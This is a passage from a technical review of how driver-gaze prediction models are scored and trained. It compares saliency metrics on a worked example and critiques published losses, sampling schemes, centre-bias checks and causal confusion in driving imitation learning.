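Here $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the maps' average values, and 1 is a perfect score. A scores 0.965 and B scores 0.927. Both maps peak on the road, and the road is so far above the average that it dominates the sum. Correlation ignores a map's contrast. A low-contrast prediction of 0.43, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.17 gets a perfect 1 because it is the human map scaled down with a constant added. Its KL divergence is 0.19, hardly better than B's, so correlation tolerates diffuse maps too.

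Similarity (SIM), also called histogram overlap, adds up the weight that the two maps share:

$$\text{SIM}=\sum_i\min(p_i,q_i)$$

Map A shares 0.82 of its weight with the human map, and map B shares 0.70. The rest of their weight is misplaced, and this measure penalizes every misplaced unit equally, wherever it came from. The washed-out map, which correlates perfectly with the human map, scores only 0.73.

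Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the fixation points themselves, before any blur. It standardises the prediction by subtracting its mean $\mu_q$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_q$, then averages the result over the $N$ places $f_k$ where people looked:

$$\text{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{q_{f_k}-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

An NSS score of 2 means the predicted values at the fixated places are on average two standard deviations above the prediction's mean. Suppose the human map came from 20 fixations, with 14 on the road, four on the pedestrian, and one each on the billboard and the sky. Prediction A then scores 1.03 and prediction B scores 0.99. In this example NSS equals the correlation times a constant, because the human map is an unblurred count of the fixations. On real maps the two differ, because NSS rewards a peak on the exact fixation point while correlation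 rewards reproducing the blurred bump around it.

Results tables also report the area under the curve (AUC) and earth mover's distance. AUC is the chance that a fixated place has a higher predicted value than a comparison place, so it depends only on how a map ranks places. B ranks the regions in the human order, while A ranks the pedestrian last. Earth mover's distance measures how far the predicted weight must move to match the human map. It is the only one of these metrics that directly distinguishes between a prediction one cell away from the pedestrian and one across the street. The others do so only to the extent that blur in the maps makes neighbouring bumps overlap.

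| Measure | Better score | A | B | Better map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | Lower | 0.016 | 0.030 | A |
| Cross-entropy | Lower | 1.92 | 1.82 | B |
| KL(human‖prediction) | Lower | 0.30 | 0.20 | B |
| Correlation | Higher | 0.965 | 0.927 | A |
| Similarity | Higher | 0.82 | 0.70 | A |
| NSS | Higher | 1.03 | 0.99 | A |

### None of these measures danger

KL divergence is not a safe choice, even though it favours B, the map that covers the pedestrian. If A put 0.04 on the pedestrian instead of 0.02, taking the difference from the road, its KL would fall to 0.18 and it would beat B, while still giving the pedestrian less weight than the billboard.

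The formulas don't account for what is in each region, so any extra weight they give pedestrians comes from the drivers' gaze. Suppose the driver had directed 0.20 of their gaze at the billboard and 0.05 at the pedestrian, and a model predicted 0.02 for the billboard and 0.05 for the pedestrian. Its KL would be 0.30, the same as for missing the pedestrian, although ignoring the billboard is harmless.

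Whether A or B is more useful depends on how the map is used. For example, a warning system might check whether the driver has looked at every region with a predicted weight above some threshold. With B and a threshold of 0.2, the system would check the road and the pedestrian. With B and a threshold of 0.1, it would also warn drivers who don't look at the sky. With A, it would ignore the pedestrian at either threshold.

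The disagreement is just as large among real driving models. In *FSDAM*, Hamid, Cui and colleagues (2025) took several networks trained on BDD-A and tested them on DR(eye)VE without further training. DeepLabV3, a network originally designed for outlining objects, had the highest correlation, at 0.67, and would have looked like the best model if only correlation had been reported. But its KL divergence was 8.78, compared with 0.77 for their own model, FSDAM, which had a correlation of 0.61. A KL divergence as high as 8.78 almost certainly means that DeepLabV3 put values near zero on places where people looked.

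### Evidence from ordinary photographs

Most systematic work on these measures comes from studies of people looking at photographs rather than driving. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2017) analysed eight metrics in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*. They found that KL divergence penalises missed fixations especially heavily, while correlation treats misses and false alarms alike. They recommended correlation and NSS for general comparisons between models, and considered measures like KL useful where a system must not miss its target.

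Bruckert, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Saliency Models*, studied what happens when the formulas used to score finished models are also used to train them. They used the same network architecture throughout, with about 1.6 million trainable parameters on top of a pretrained image-recognition network, and changed only the loss and, where the loss required it, the final output layer. They trained on 500 photographs, validated on 200, and tested on 299. They tried more than a dozen losses and several combinations, and scored each result on seven metrics.

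| Training loss | KL (lower is better) | CC | SIM | NSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 0.947 | 0.639 | 0.449 | 2.06 |
| Squared error, ML-Net weights | 1.604 | 0.690 | 0.596 | 2.25 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.890 | 0.662 | 0.471 | 2.12 |
| KL divergence | 0.834 | 0.633 | 0.489 | 1.79 |
| Correlation | 0.916 | 0.694 | 0.499 | 1.82 |
| NSS | 1.350 | 0.674 | 0.433 | 2.31 |
| KL + CC + NSS | 0.957 | 0.729 | 0.575 | 2.25 |

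The network trained with ML-Net's weighted squared error had the best similarity in the comparison and the worst KL. Training on NSS gave the best NSS and the second-worst KL. The best KL, 0.769, came from another form of weighted squared error, not from training on KL. One possible reason is that the KL loss printed in the paper puts the prediction first. If Bruckert and colleagues trained with that formula, the loss may have measured divergence in the opposite direction to the metric.

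Combining KL, correlation and NSS losses raised the correlation score to 0.729, but the KL score was slightly worse than with plain squared error. Adding three more losses and a term that pulls predictions towards the average training map improved KL to 0.801 and left correlation unchanged. The gain in correlation is 5% over the best single loss, which was correlation itself. Bruckert and colleagues describe the gain as up to 14%, but that is relative to plain squared error, a weak baseline.

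The table gives one score per loss and no spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how many of the smaller differences are real. One check is possible because Bruckert and colleagues also tested a weighted cross-entropy, in which the two halves of the formula get weights $w$ and $1-w$. With $w=0.5$, this is ordinary cross-entropy divided by two, so both losses have the same best answer. Yet the two networks scored 0.662 and 0.674 on correlation, and 0.890 and 0.987 on KL. Halving the loss halves the size of each training step, and either that or chance moved KL by 0.10. Differences of that size are therefore little evidence that one formula is better than another. The combination's 0.035 lead in correlation over the best single loss is more credible, because it is about three times the 0.012 gap between these two networks.

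*What Catches the Eye?* (2018) compared losses earlier on the same collection of photographs as Bruckert and colleagues, but with a different network. Training with plain squared error gave a higher similarity score (0.532) than training with cross-entropy (0.488). Bruckert and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.449 for squared error and 0.471 for cross-entropy, so a ranking of losses from one network may not carry over to another.

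The advantage of combining losses was more consistent. On CAT2000, a set of 2,000 images in 20 categories, the largest combination reached a correlation of 0.594, compared with 0.508 for ML-Net's weighted squared error. On screenshots of web pages, the correlations were 0.424 and 0.395. When Bruckert and colleagues retrained a second network, SAM-VGG, correlation rose only from 0.735 to 0.751, and similarity fell from 0.677 to 0.647. None of these images came from driving, so the results are a reason to test combined losses on road scenes but don't show which one to use there.

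### Combining losses in driving models

Papers on driving attention now often combine several measures in one loss. The argument for this is that the measures penalize different mistakes. KL heavily penalizes missing a pedestrian, similarity heavily penalizes putting weight on the sky, and NSS rewards a peak in the right place.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EraW-Net*, combine four. Their network receives a video of the driver's face as well as one of the road, and estimates where this particular driver is looking. Its loss is

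$$L=\text{KL}-0.2\,\text{SIM}-0.1\,\text{CC}-0.005\,\text{NSS}$$

Similarity, correlation and NSS have minus signs in the loss because a good map scores high on all three. With plus signs, training would push the model towards maps that correlate poorly with gaze. The total loss can be negative, which does no harm.

The weights have much less theory behind them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues say they set theirs empirically. Bruckert and colleagues took theirs from an earlier saliency model: 10 for KL, −2 for correlation and −1 for NSS. They gave the extra losses in their larger combination a weight of 1, which they call arbitrary. Relative to KL, they weight NSS 20 times as heavily as EraW-Net does.

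The weights in a combined loss can change which map training favours, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. In the four-region example, B has the lower loss with either paper's weights. With equal weights (1 for KL, −1 for similarity and correlation), A's loss would be −1.48 and B's −1.43, so training would favour A, which misses the pedestrian.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues also trained their network with different subsets of the four terms, on the Look Both Ways recordings:

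| Terms in the loss | KL (lower is better) | CC | SIM | NSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | 2.42 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 2.53 |
| NSS | 2.44 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 2.53 |
| SIM | 2.43 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 2.50 |
| SIM + NSS | 2.37 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 2.47 |
| KL + NSS | 1.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 2.46 |
| KL + SIM + CC | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 2.47 |
| All four | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 2.63 |

Every loss without a KL term left KL at about 2.4, so a model can reach a respectable correlation while nearly ignoring places where the driver looked. The table has no row for KL alone, so readers can't tell how much the other three terms add to it. Adding NSS last improved all four scores, which is surprising because the term contributes only about 0.013 to the loss (an NSS of 2.63 times a weight of 0.005), while KL contributes 0.93. A small term can matter if its slope is steep, but the improvement could also come from an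 unusually good training run, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues report no repeats.

EraW-Net's loss also consists of exactly the four metrics used to evaluate it, which makes its final scores less informative. Compared with the method of Kasahara and colleagues, it lowered KL from 1.14 to 0.93, an improvement of nearly 19%. Correlation and NSS improved by about 3%, and similarity fell slightly. The largest gain was therefore in KL, which has the largest weight in the loss. Most of the rival methods estimate a gaze direction, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues convert into a map with a fixed formula, so training could not adapt the shape of those maps to the metrics. Part of EraW-Net's lead may come from a better estimate of the driver's attention and part from training on the scoring metrics, but the published scores can't separate the two.

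Zhou, Liu and colleagues attribute the low similarity score partly to their model's irregular maps, which they consider closer to how drivers scan a scene than the single spot in the human map. They may well be right, but if a more realistic map can score worse, better scores on the other three measures are weak evidence of realism.

### FSDAM's penalty for diffuse maps

Another option is to keep KL and add a term aimed at its known weakness. Hamid and colleagues trained FSDAM on only 90 annotated examples and found that with so little data, KL alone gave overly diffuse maps. They added what they call a blur-gap regulariser. It takes the predicted map $q$, blurs it slightly to get $\tilde q$, and compares how well the two fit the human map:

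$$L=\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+0.3\,\max\!\big(0,\ \text{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde q)-\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+0.05\big)$$

The idea is that blurring spoils a sharp, well-placed map but barely changes one that is already diffuse. According to the paper, the penalty applies when blurring doesn't make the prediction worse.

The printed formula does the opposite of its description. For a prediction with a KL of 1.13, if blurring raises the KL to 1.30, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.22, or 0.066. If blurring raises it only to 1.14, the penalty is 0.018, so the sharper map gets the larger penalty. Swapping the two KL terms inside the brackets would make the formula match the description, with penalties of 0 and 0.012 respectively.

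Oddly, the printed version may sharpen maps anyway. Whenever the bracket is positive, the loss simplifies to

$$L=0.7\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+0.3\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde q)+0.015$$

Training now has to make both the predicted map and its blurred copy fit the human map. The blurred copy fits best when the predicted map is narrower than the human map, so training somewhat favours sharper predictions.

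The version that matches the description also has a weakness, because it lowers the loss when the blurred copy fits badly. Suppose the human map is one round bump with a standard deviation of two cells, and the blur has a standard deviation of one cell. The penalty is then about 0.008 for a perfect prediction, but only about 0.004 for one that is 5% too wide. Close to the right answer, the penalty therefore pushes predictions to be wider. Anyone who reuses it should check which sign the code has and measure how the penalty affects the maps' width.

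Hamid and colleagues' results don't show whether the penalty works, because none of their experiments removes only the penalty. Their main ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, compares four architectures: one that only predicts gaze, one that only writes captions explaining it, one that does both through shared attention layers, and the full model, which has separate attention layers for each task. The full model's KL was 31.9% lower than the gaze-only version's, and its NSS was 66.7% higher. Other experiments vary the captions, the number of examples and the choice of training frames. In the supplement, Hamid and colleagues partly credit the penalty for FSDAM's performance with little data, but that is a conjecture. The supplement also shows cluttered scenes in which the model still spreads its attention too widely.

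FSDAM estimates how much its scores vary by chance, which most papers in this literature don't do. Its KL on BDD-A was 1.13, 1.17 and 1.11 over three training runs with different random seeds. The paper presents 1.13 as an improvement over LLada, which scored 1.16 after training on the full dataset. That difference is smaller than the spread between FSDAM's runs, so the scores don't show that FSDAM is better, though matching LLada with 90 examples is impressive.

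### A procedure for choosing and checking a loss

No published comparison is strong enough to establish one best loss for driving. A reasonable procedure is to start with KL, because missing something that drivers looked at is usually the more serious mistake, and to keep added terms only if they improve the results.

1. Write down what the map is for and which mistakes matter. A warning system that misses a pedestrian fails differently from one that warns about the sky, and the threshold at which the system acts on the map belongs in this decision.

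2. Make the model's output sum to one, as the human map does, and fix the constant that prevents division by zero. Use the same constant for every model in the comparison.

3. Run the code on the four-region example before training anything. KL should come out at 0.300 for A and 0.201 for B. If the results are 0.155 and 0.227, the maps are in the wrong order. This takes a minute and would catch real mistakes. The KL formula printed in the EraW-Net paper has the prediction where the human map should be in the top of the fraction, which makes the result almost independent of the prediction.

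4. Train with KL alone, at least three times with different random seeds. The spread between these runs is the smallest difference worth discussing. This run also supplies the row that is missing from EraW-Net's table.

5. If the maps are too diffuse, add one term, such as similarity, and try several weights. Log the size of each term and of its gradient, to see whether the new term has any influence. Choose the weight on validation videos from drivers and routes that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. Keep the term only if the gain exceeds the spread from step 4. How much each frame should count in the average is a separate decision.

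6. Judge the result with a measure that the loss doesn't contain. One candidate is the share of predicted weight that falls inside the outlines of pedestrians, on frames in which a pedestrian made the driver brake. In the example that share is 0.02 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for the driver. It needs labels for the pedestrians and for the cause of the braking, and a model could satisfy it by marking every pedestrian in sight, so it has to sit beside a check on how much weight the model puts on irrelevant regions.

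## Keeping the model from always looking straight ahead

Drivers have good reasons to look at the road ahead, so a good gaze predictor should predict that they will most of the time. The weighting of frames in training determines how much the predictor gains by recognising when drivers look elsewhere.

### The best map for a model that ignores the image

Suppose a model outputs the same map $q$ for every frame. Let $p_t(x)$ be the human map's value in cell $x$ of frame $t$, and let $m(x)$ be the average of those values over all $N$ frames. The KL divergence for one frame splits into two sums:

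$$\text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p_t(x)\ln p_t(x)-\sum_x p_t(x)\ln q(x)$$

The choice of $q$ affects only the sum on the right. Averaging that sum over all frames replaces $p_t$ with $m$, because $q$ is the same in every frame. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x m(x)\ln m(x)$ then gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,m)+\text{KL}(m\,\|\,q)$$

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two maps are identical. The best fixed map is therefore $m$, the average of all the human maps. The remaining loss measures how much the human maps for individual frames differ from that average, and a model can reduce it only by predicting different maps for different frames.

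A simple example has 100 frames, each divided into two regions, the centre and the side. In 95 ordinary frames, the human map puts 0.9 on the centre and 0.1 on the side. In the other five, which show hazards, these values are reversed. The average map therefore puts 0.86 on the centre and 0.14 on the side. A model that always predicts this average has a loss of 0.007 on each ordinary frame and 1.46 on each hazard frame, averaging 0.08. A perfect model would score 0, so learning to recognise the hazards lowers the average loss by only 0.08.

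If the hazard frames get half of the total weight, each counts 19 times as much as an ordinary frame. The best fixed map becomes 0.5 and 0.5, and its loss is 0.37 on every frame. Telling the frames apart now lowers the loss by 0.37, more than four times as much as before.

Weighting also changes what a model predicts for ambiguous frames. Suppose one in five of the frames with a dark shape at the kerb is a hazard frame, and the model can't distinguish these from the rest. Its best prediction puts 0.26 of the predicted attention on the side without weights, and 0.76 with the weights above. That may suit a warning system, where checking the kerb too often is better than checking it too rarely, but the map no longer estimates how often drivers look there.

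### How trained networks compare with a fixed map

Palazzi and colleagues compared the average training map with neural networks on DR(eye)VE. The map, which never changes, scored a KL of 1.60. ML-Net, retrained on the same driving data, did worse at 2.00, as did a video network called RMDN at 1.77. The team's own network, which combines colour, motion and a labelled outline of the scene, did better at 1.40.

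The ranking changes on the "acting" frames, such as turns and overtaking. There the average map scored 2.35, level with ML-Net and worse than RMDN's 2.13. Palazzi and colleagues' network scored 1.80. Its lead over the average map was 0.55 on these frames but only 0.20 on all frames, so the overall score hid most of what the network had learned.

RMDN also collapsed onto the average training map. Although it received 16 frames of video, it produced almost the same map every time, and the KL divergence between its predictions and the average was only 0.11.

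Driving-attention networks easily learn to predict that the driver is looking straight ahead, whatever the scene. Xia and colleagues found that theirs got stuck predicting a small patch in the centre unless they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When they replaced the layer that combines successive frames with one that doesn't preserve the image's layout, the network again tended to attend only to the centre. A network can probably learn to predict the same map for every image by adjusting little more than its last layer, whereas learning to recognise a pedestrian takes much longer.

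### Training more often on unusual frames

Xia and colleagues' remedy, human weighted sampling, uses the drivers' gaze to decide which frames matter. It assumes that when people look somewhere unusual, something important is happening. The procedure has five steps.

1. Average the human maps over each clip of about ten seconds.
2. For every frame, compute the KL divergence between its human map and that clip's average.
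3. Convert the divergence into a sampling weight. Below 1, the weight is low and constant, so training still includes some ordinary frames. Between 1 and 3, the weight is inversely proportional to how common that divergence is, which makes all values in the range equally frequent. Above 3, it stays constant, to keep the model from overfitting to a few extreme frames.
4. Cap the weights in the first second and the last half-second of each clip at one sample per pass through the data. Viewers sometimes looked in odd places there merely because the breaks between clips had distracted them.
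5. Add up the weights in each run of six frames, which covers two seconds of video, and sample runs in proportion to their totals.

Sampling a frame twice as often has the same average effect on training as doubling its loss. Xia and colleagues trained the same network with and without the method and tested it on 306 clips from BDD-A, their laboratory dataset of braking events. They also reported scores for the frames whose human attention maps had a KL divergence above 2 from the clip's average. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

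| Prediction | KL, all frames | KL, unusual frames | Correlation, unusual frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average training map | 1.50 (1.45–1.54) | 1.87 (1.80–1.94) | 0.36 (0.34–0.37) |
| Network, equal sampling | 1.24 (1.21–1.28) | 1.71 (1.65–1.79) | 0.41 (0.40–0.43) |
| Network, human weighted sampling | 1.24 (1.21–1.27) | 1.67 (1.61–1.73) | 0.44 (0.42–0.45) |

The method did no harm on ordinary driving, even though its training frames are distributed differently from the test set's. Its benefit on unusual frames is less certain. KL fell by 0.04, but the intervals overlap. Because both versions were tested on the same frames, a direct test of the difference could still clearly favour the method, but the paper doesn't report one. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

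Even with the new sampling, the network did not do well on the unusual frames, which the method was designed to handle. It beat the fixed map by 0.20 on those frames, compared with 0.26 on all frames.

Xia and colleagues also examined which pedestrians the network marked. Viewers attended to 33% of all the pedestrians that an object detector found, and to 48% (interval 42–55%) of those that the network marked. The network was therefore doing more than detecting pedestrians, although viewers ignored about half of those it marked.

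*MEDIRL* (Baee, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019) replaced the weights with a cutoff. Its model treats each fixation as a decision and uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward that would explain attentive drivers' choices. For training, the researchers kept only six-frame sequences with a KL divergence of at least 0.89 from the video's average map. They also discarded sequences in which more than 40% of the gaze was on irrelevant objects, such as trees and advertisements.

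A cutoff can lead a model to learn a different fixed map. In the two-region example, it would remove all 95 ordinary frames, and a model could then get a perfect score by always looking to the side. Real unusual frames vary much more, but keeping some ordinary frames, as Xia and colleagues do, is safer.

Baee and colleagues' ablations remove input features and don't test what the cutoff contributes. In the most striking result, adding a label for what the car is doing (keeping its lane, merging or braking) lowered KL on BDD-A from 3.07 to 0.87 in a model that already had the lanes, the lead vehicle and the distances to objects. On EyeCar, their set of rear-end collision videos, the label lowered KL from 3.43 to 2.78.

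There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Features were removed by setting them to zero, and if the network wasn't retrained afterward, the poor scores partly reflect the loss of an input it had learned to depend on. The full model's KL on EyeCar is also 2.51 in the main paper but 0.81 in the supplement, although both describe the model as trained on BDD-A. Still, the task label is promising because it addresses a problem that no choice of weights can.

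### Moving the road out of the centre

A fixed map works only while the road stays in the same part of the image, so another approach is to move the road within the image. Palazzi and colleagues shrink each training frame to 256 × 256 pixels and cut out a random 112 × 112 square, less than a fifth of the area. In a square from the left of the frame, the road ahead may be at the right-hand edge or missing, so the network has to use appearance to find what the driver was looking at.

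Training on cropped frames teaches the network to predict patches of gaze that are too large, because a patch fills a larger share of a small square than of the whole frame. Palazzi and colleagues therefore train a second stream on the whole frame to refine the rough prediction, and they use only that stream after training.

Qi, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Unsupervised Attention Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, combine cropping with image mixing. Ordinary mixing, known as mixup, blends two training images and blends their maps in the same proportion:

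$$\tilde I=\lambda I_i+(1-\lambda)I_j,\qquad \tilde Y=\lambda Y_i+(1-\lambda)Y_j$$

Here $I_i$ and $I_j$ are the images, $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ are their maps, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues use a variant called RegMixup, which makes the blends more even and uses them alongside the original images instead of in their place. Their loss adds up the errors on whole frames, crops and blends of each. A blend of two crops often has gaze in two separate places, neither near the centre, so no single patch can match it.

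They call their augmentation method RoboMixup. The name also covers a different way of mixing, which uses predicted attention as the blending weights. That version is for noisy and foggy images, not for correcting centre bias.

The underlying network comes from their earlier conference paper and does not train on driver gaze. Its targets come from ML-Net and UNISAL, two saliency models trained on ordinary photographs. The method raises the target values on objects such as pedestrians, bicycles and stop signs, and learns how much weight to give each saliency model. On BDD-A, the network scored 1.233 with ML-Net's maps alone, 1.134 with learned weights for both models, and 1.099 with the traffic objects added. The basic network trained on human gaze maps scored 1.039.

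A network that had never seen where a driver looked scored within 0.06 of one trained on drivers' gaze. This is impressive, but it also makes a good average score less meaningful.

To test for centre bias, Qi and colleagues scored frames in BDD-A whose maps lay further and further from the average map:

| Training method | KL, distance above 2 | KL, above 3 | KL, above 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
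| Earlier network, no change | 1.138 | 1.318 | 1.559 |
| Human weighted sampling | 1.125 | 1.301 | 1.542 |
| Random cropping alone | 1.182 | 1.319 | 1.480 |
| RegMixup alone | 1.347 | 1.466 | 1.582 |
| Cropping and RegMixup | 1.139 | 1.250 | 1.382 |

The combination made no difference at the lowest threshold and lowered KL by 11% at the highest. Cropping alone also helped on the most unusual frames but hurt on the others, and RegMixup alone made results worse at every threshold. Human weighted sampling lowered KL by 0.01 to 0.02 at every threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, Qi and colleagues report their network's score on BDD-A as 1.099 ± 0.016, so the gain from human weighted sampling could be chance, but the combination's gain of 0.18 at the highest threshold very probably isn't.

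Thresholds for distance from the average can't be compared directly between papers. Frames above 2 were hardly more difficult than usual for Qi and colleagues' network (1.138, against 1.112 on the whole test set), but for Xia and colleagues' equally sampled network, KL rose from 1.24 to 1.71 on frames above the same threshold. The two groups evidently measured distance differently.

### Telling the model where the car is going

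Cropping and weighting both push a model to use the image more, but a driver's gaze also depends on things the image doesn't show. The derivation above applies to any group of frames that a model can't distinguish, so its best prediction for them is the average of their human maps. If half the drivers at a junction look left to turn and half look ahead, the lowest possible loss is 0.37 with the two maps from the earlier example. Changing the weights makes the prediction better for one group and worse for the other, while adding the route as an input can reduce the loss to zero.

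In *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023) labelled every frame of DR(eye)VE with the car's manoeuvre, the type of junction and whether the driver had priority. Their network, SCOUT, takes this information as an input. The dataset is lopsided, with the car driving straight in 93% of frames.

SCOUT receives 16 frames of video and up to three kinds of extra information. The first is general (weather, time of day and type of area). The second describes what the car is doing now, including its speed. The third, called local context, consists of the next turn, the distance to the next junction and who has priority there. The model receives the distance only when a navigation system would normally announce the turn, about 150 metres ahead at 50 km/h. The network uses cross-attention to weight its visual features according to the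 extra information.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared this with two remedies that use no task information. Both rely on a frame's distance from the video's average map. One uses that distance to weight the frame's loss, and the other uses it to sample more distant frames more often, as Xia and colleagues do. All the scores below are KL divergences.

| Frames | No remedy | Weighted loss | Weighted sampling | Local context |
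| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Steady speed, same lane | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Turning or changing lane while changing speed | 1.99 | 1.88 | 1.86 | 1.62 |
| Junction without lights, giving way | 3.11 | 2.74 | 2.62 | 2.09 |
| Roundabout, giving way | 2.89 | 2.60 | 2.61 | 2.03 |
| Roundabout, with priority | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

Local context helped most where drivers have to look to the side. At junctions without lights it lowered KL by a third, about twice as much as weighted sampling did. Adding the general information and the current action gave no further gain overall (0.94). The paper's table has no version that combines weighting with task inputs. It also gives only one score per version, so the smaller differences may not be real.

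The last row shows that these remedies can overcorrect. Drivers with priority at a roundabout mostly keep looking ahead, and every remedy made the predictions there worse. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute SCOUT's decline to predicting that drivers near a junction will look at the edges of the road, whether or not they need to.

Part of the gain at junctions where the driver gives way might come from how Kotseruba and Tsotsos made the labels. Their annotations mark the start of such a junction at the frame in which the driver first looks at the crossing road. If the priority label that SCOUT receives switches on at the same frame, the network's input reveals when the driver looked. Repeating the experiment with labels based only on the car's position would settle this. A system in a real car would need such labels anyway, because Kotseruba and Tsotsos wrote many of theirs by hand.

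### When unusual gaze is not important gaze

Human weighted sampling and MEDIRL's cutoff both assume that unusual gaze marks an important moment. This can fail in either direction.

Gaze can be unusual for reasons unrelated to danger. DR(eye)VE's off-centre frames include tracker errors and distracted drivers, and a method that measures only distance from the average gives those frames extra weight. MEDIRL's 40% rule removes some of the distraction, but it needs a list of irrelevant objects and can't detect an inaccurate map.

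Wrong maps are common enough to matter. Before training SCOUT, Kotseruba and Tsotsos checked DR(eye)VE's processing and found that the videos from the glasses and the roof camera were out of sync by more than a second in 10% of recordings. The published maps included blinks and saccades, so a quick look down at the speedometer left a trail of false gaze points across the road. When drivers looked out of the side window, the software scattered their gaze over the road image at random. These errors tend to make a map look unusual. Even after correcting them, they suspected that large weights were amplifying noise, because the weights didn't always coincide with anything the driver was doing.

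Waiting at a red light causes a similar problem. When the car is stationary, the driver's gaze wanders, and SCOUT without task inputs predicted it worse (2.43) than gaze during turns and lane changes at a steady speed (1.62). Stationary frames make up 6.5% of DR(eye)VE, about as much as all turns and lane changes together. A weighting method may therefore give as much weight to idle glances as to checks for traffic.

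The assumption also fails when drivers look where they usually do during a dangerous moment. If the car in front brakes hard, the driver looks straight ahead at the danger. The frame's gaze map stays close to the average map, so the frame gets the lowest weight. This is a particular problem for MEDIRL, which aims to predict gaze before rear-end collisions. If the driver watches the brake lights ahead throughout, the cutoff may discard the whole sequence.

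Measuring distance from the clip's own average adds another error. Suppose a driver watches a pedestrian for eight seconds of a ten-second clip and the road for the other two. The average map then lies mostly on the pedestrian, so the road frames differ from it most. If each frame's map puts all its weight on one place, the divergence is 1.6 for road frames and 0.2 for pedestrian frames, so human weighted sampling would favour the road frames.

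The weights would be better based on something other than gaze, such as hard braking, a manoeuvre label or the viewers' key presses in BDD-A, but none of these papers tests that. Until someone does, it makes sense to weight moderately, keep the ordinary frames, and check a sample of the most heavily weighted frames by hand.

### Checks for centre bias

The easiest way to check whether a model does more than look straight ahead is to score the average training map on the test set, using the same code that scores the model. The code matters because Kotseruba and Tsotsos scored identical predictions from Palazzi and colleagues' network with two implementations of KL divergence and got 1.59 and 2.63. A fixed-map score copied from another paper is therefore useless as a baseline.

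Palazzi and colleagues also report information gain, which compares the model $q$ with the average map $m$ directly:

$$\text{IG}=\sum_x p(x)\big[\log_2 q(x)-\log_2 m(x)\big]$$

A model that outputs the average map has an information gain of zero. For maps that sum to one, information gain equals the average map's KL minus the model's KL, divided by $\ln 2$, so the two measures should always agree on whether a model beats the average map. They disagree in Palazzi and colleagues' results, where an earlier network of theirs has a better KL than the average map (1.48 against 1.60) but an information gain of −0.21. The two calculations probably handled small values or normalisation differently. Anyone who reports both measures can test their code by checking that the two agree.

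Another useful check is the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the average map, which Palazzi and colleagues computed for RMDN. This needs no human data. A value near zero means the model has collapsed, whatever its other scores.

The next step is to score each situation separately, against its own fixed-map baseline. In Kotseruba and Tsotsos's benchmark, a driving-attention network called ADA had an overall KL of 1.33, close to the 1.21 of ViNet, a general video saliency model retrained on driving. On motorway slip roads where the driver had to give way, ADA scored 6.77 and ViNet 1.97. Slip roads make up less than 1% of the frames, so the difference hardly affects the average.

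It is better to choose these situations by what happened on the road than by where people looked. Selecting frames because they are far from the average map guarantees that the fixed map does badly on them. It also includes tracker errors and misses events straight ahead, such as a car braking. Researchers can label turns, junctions where the driver gives way, hard braking and pedestrians entering the road without gaze data. The list should also include some quiet situations, such as roundabouts with priority, to catch a model that has learned to look sideways all the time.

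Finally, researchers can count the objects a model marks. Recall is the share of relevant objects that the model marks, and precision is the share of marked objects that are relevant. Xia and colleagues found that every model did well at marking cars, because cars tend to be in the centre of the image, where a fixed map marks them too. The models differed much more on pedestrians and cyclists, and the fixed map missed a large proportion of those that people had looked at. Researchers need to report precision alongside recall. They also need a definition of "relevant" that doesn't depend entirely on gaze, because otherwise a cyclist whom every viewer overlooked will not count as missed when the model overlooks them too.

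## Recognising when a driving loss rewards the wrong cue

A gaze predictor that always marks the road ahead is fairly easy to spot because its map hardly changes. A driving policy that relies on the wrong cue is harder to spot because its actions on recorded data can match the human driver's almost exactly.

Behaviour cloning minimises the average difference $\ell$ between the actions of the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the expert's actions $a_t$:

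$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t),\,a_t\big)$$

The observation $o_t$ affects the loss only through the policy's output. Two policies that output the same actions on the recorded frames therefore have the same loss, even if one brakes in response to the pedestrian and the other in response to a cue that merely coincides with braking.

The standard illustration comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A driver brakes for pedestrians, and a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One policy sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while another sees the same image with the dashboard hidden. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, the first policy brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only when the policy brakes, so it never brakes. The second policy cannot see the light, so it has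 to rely on seeing the pedestrian.

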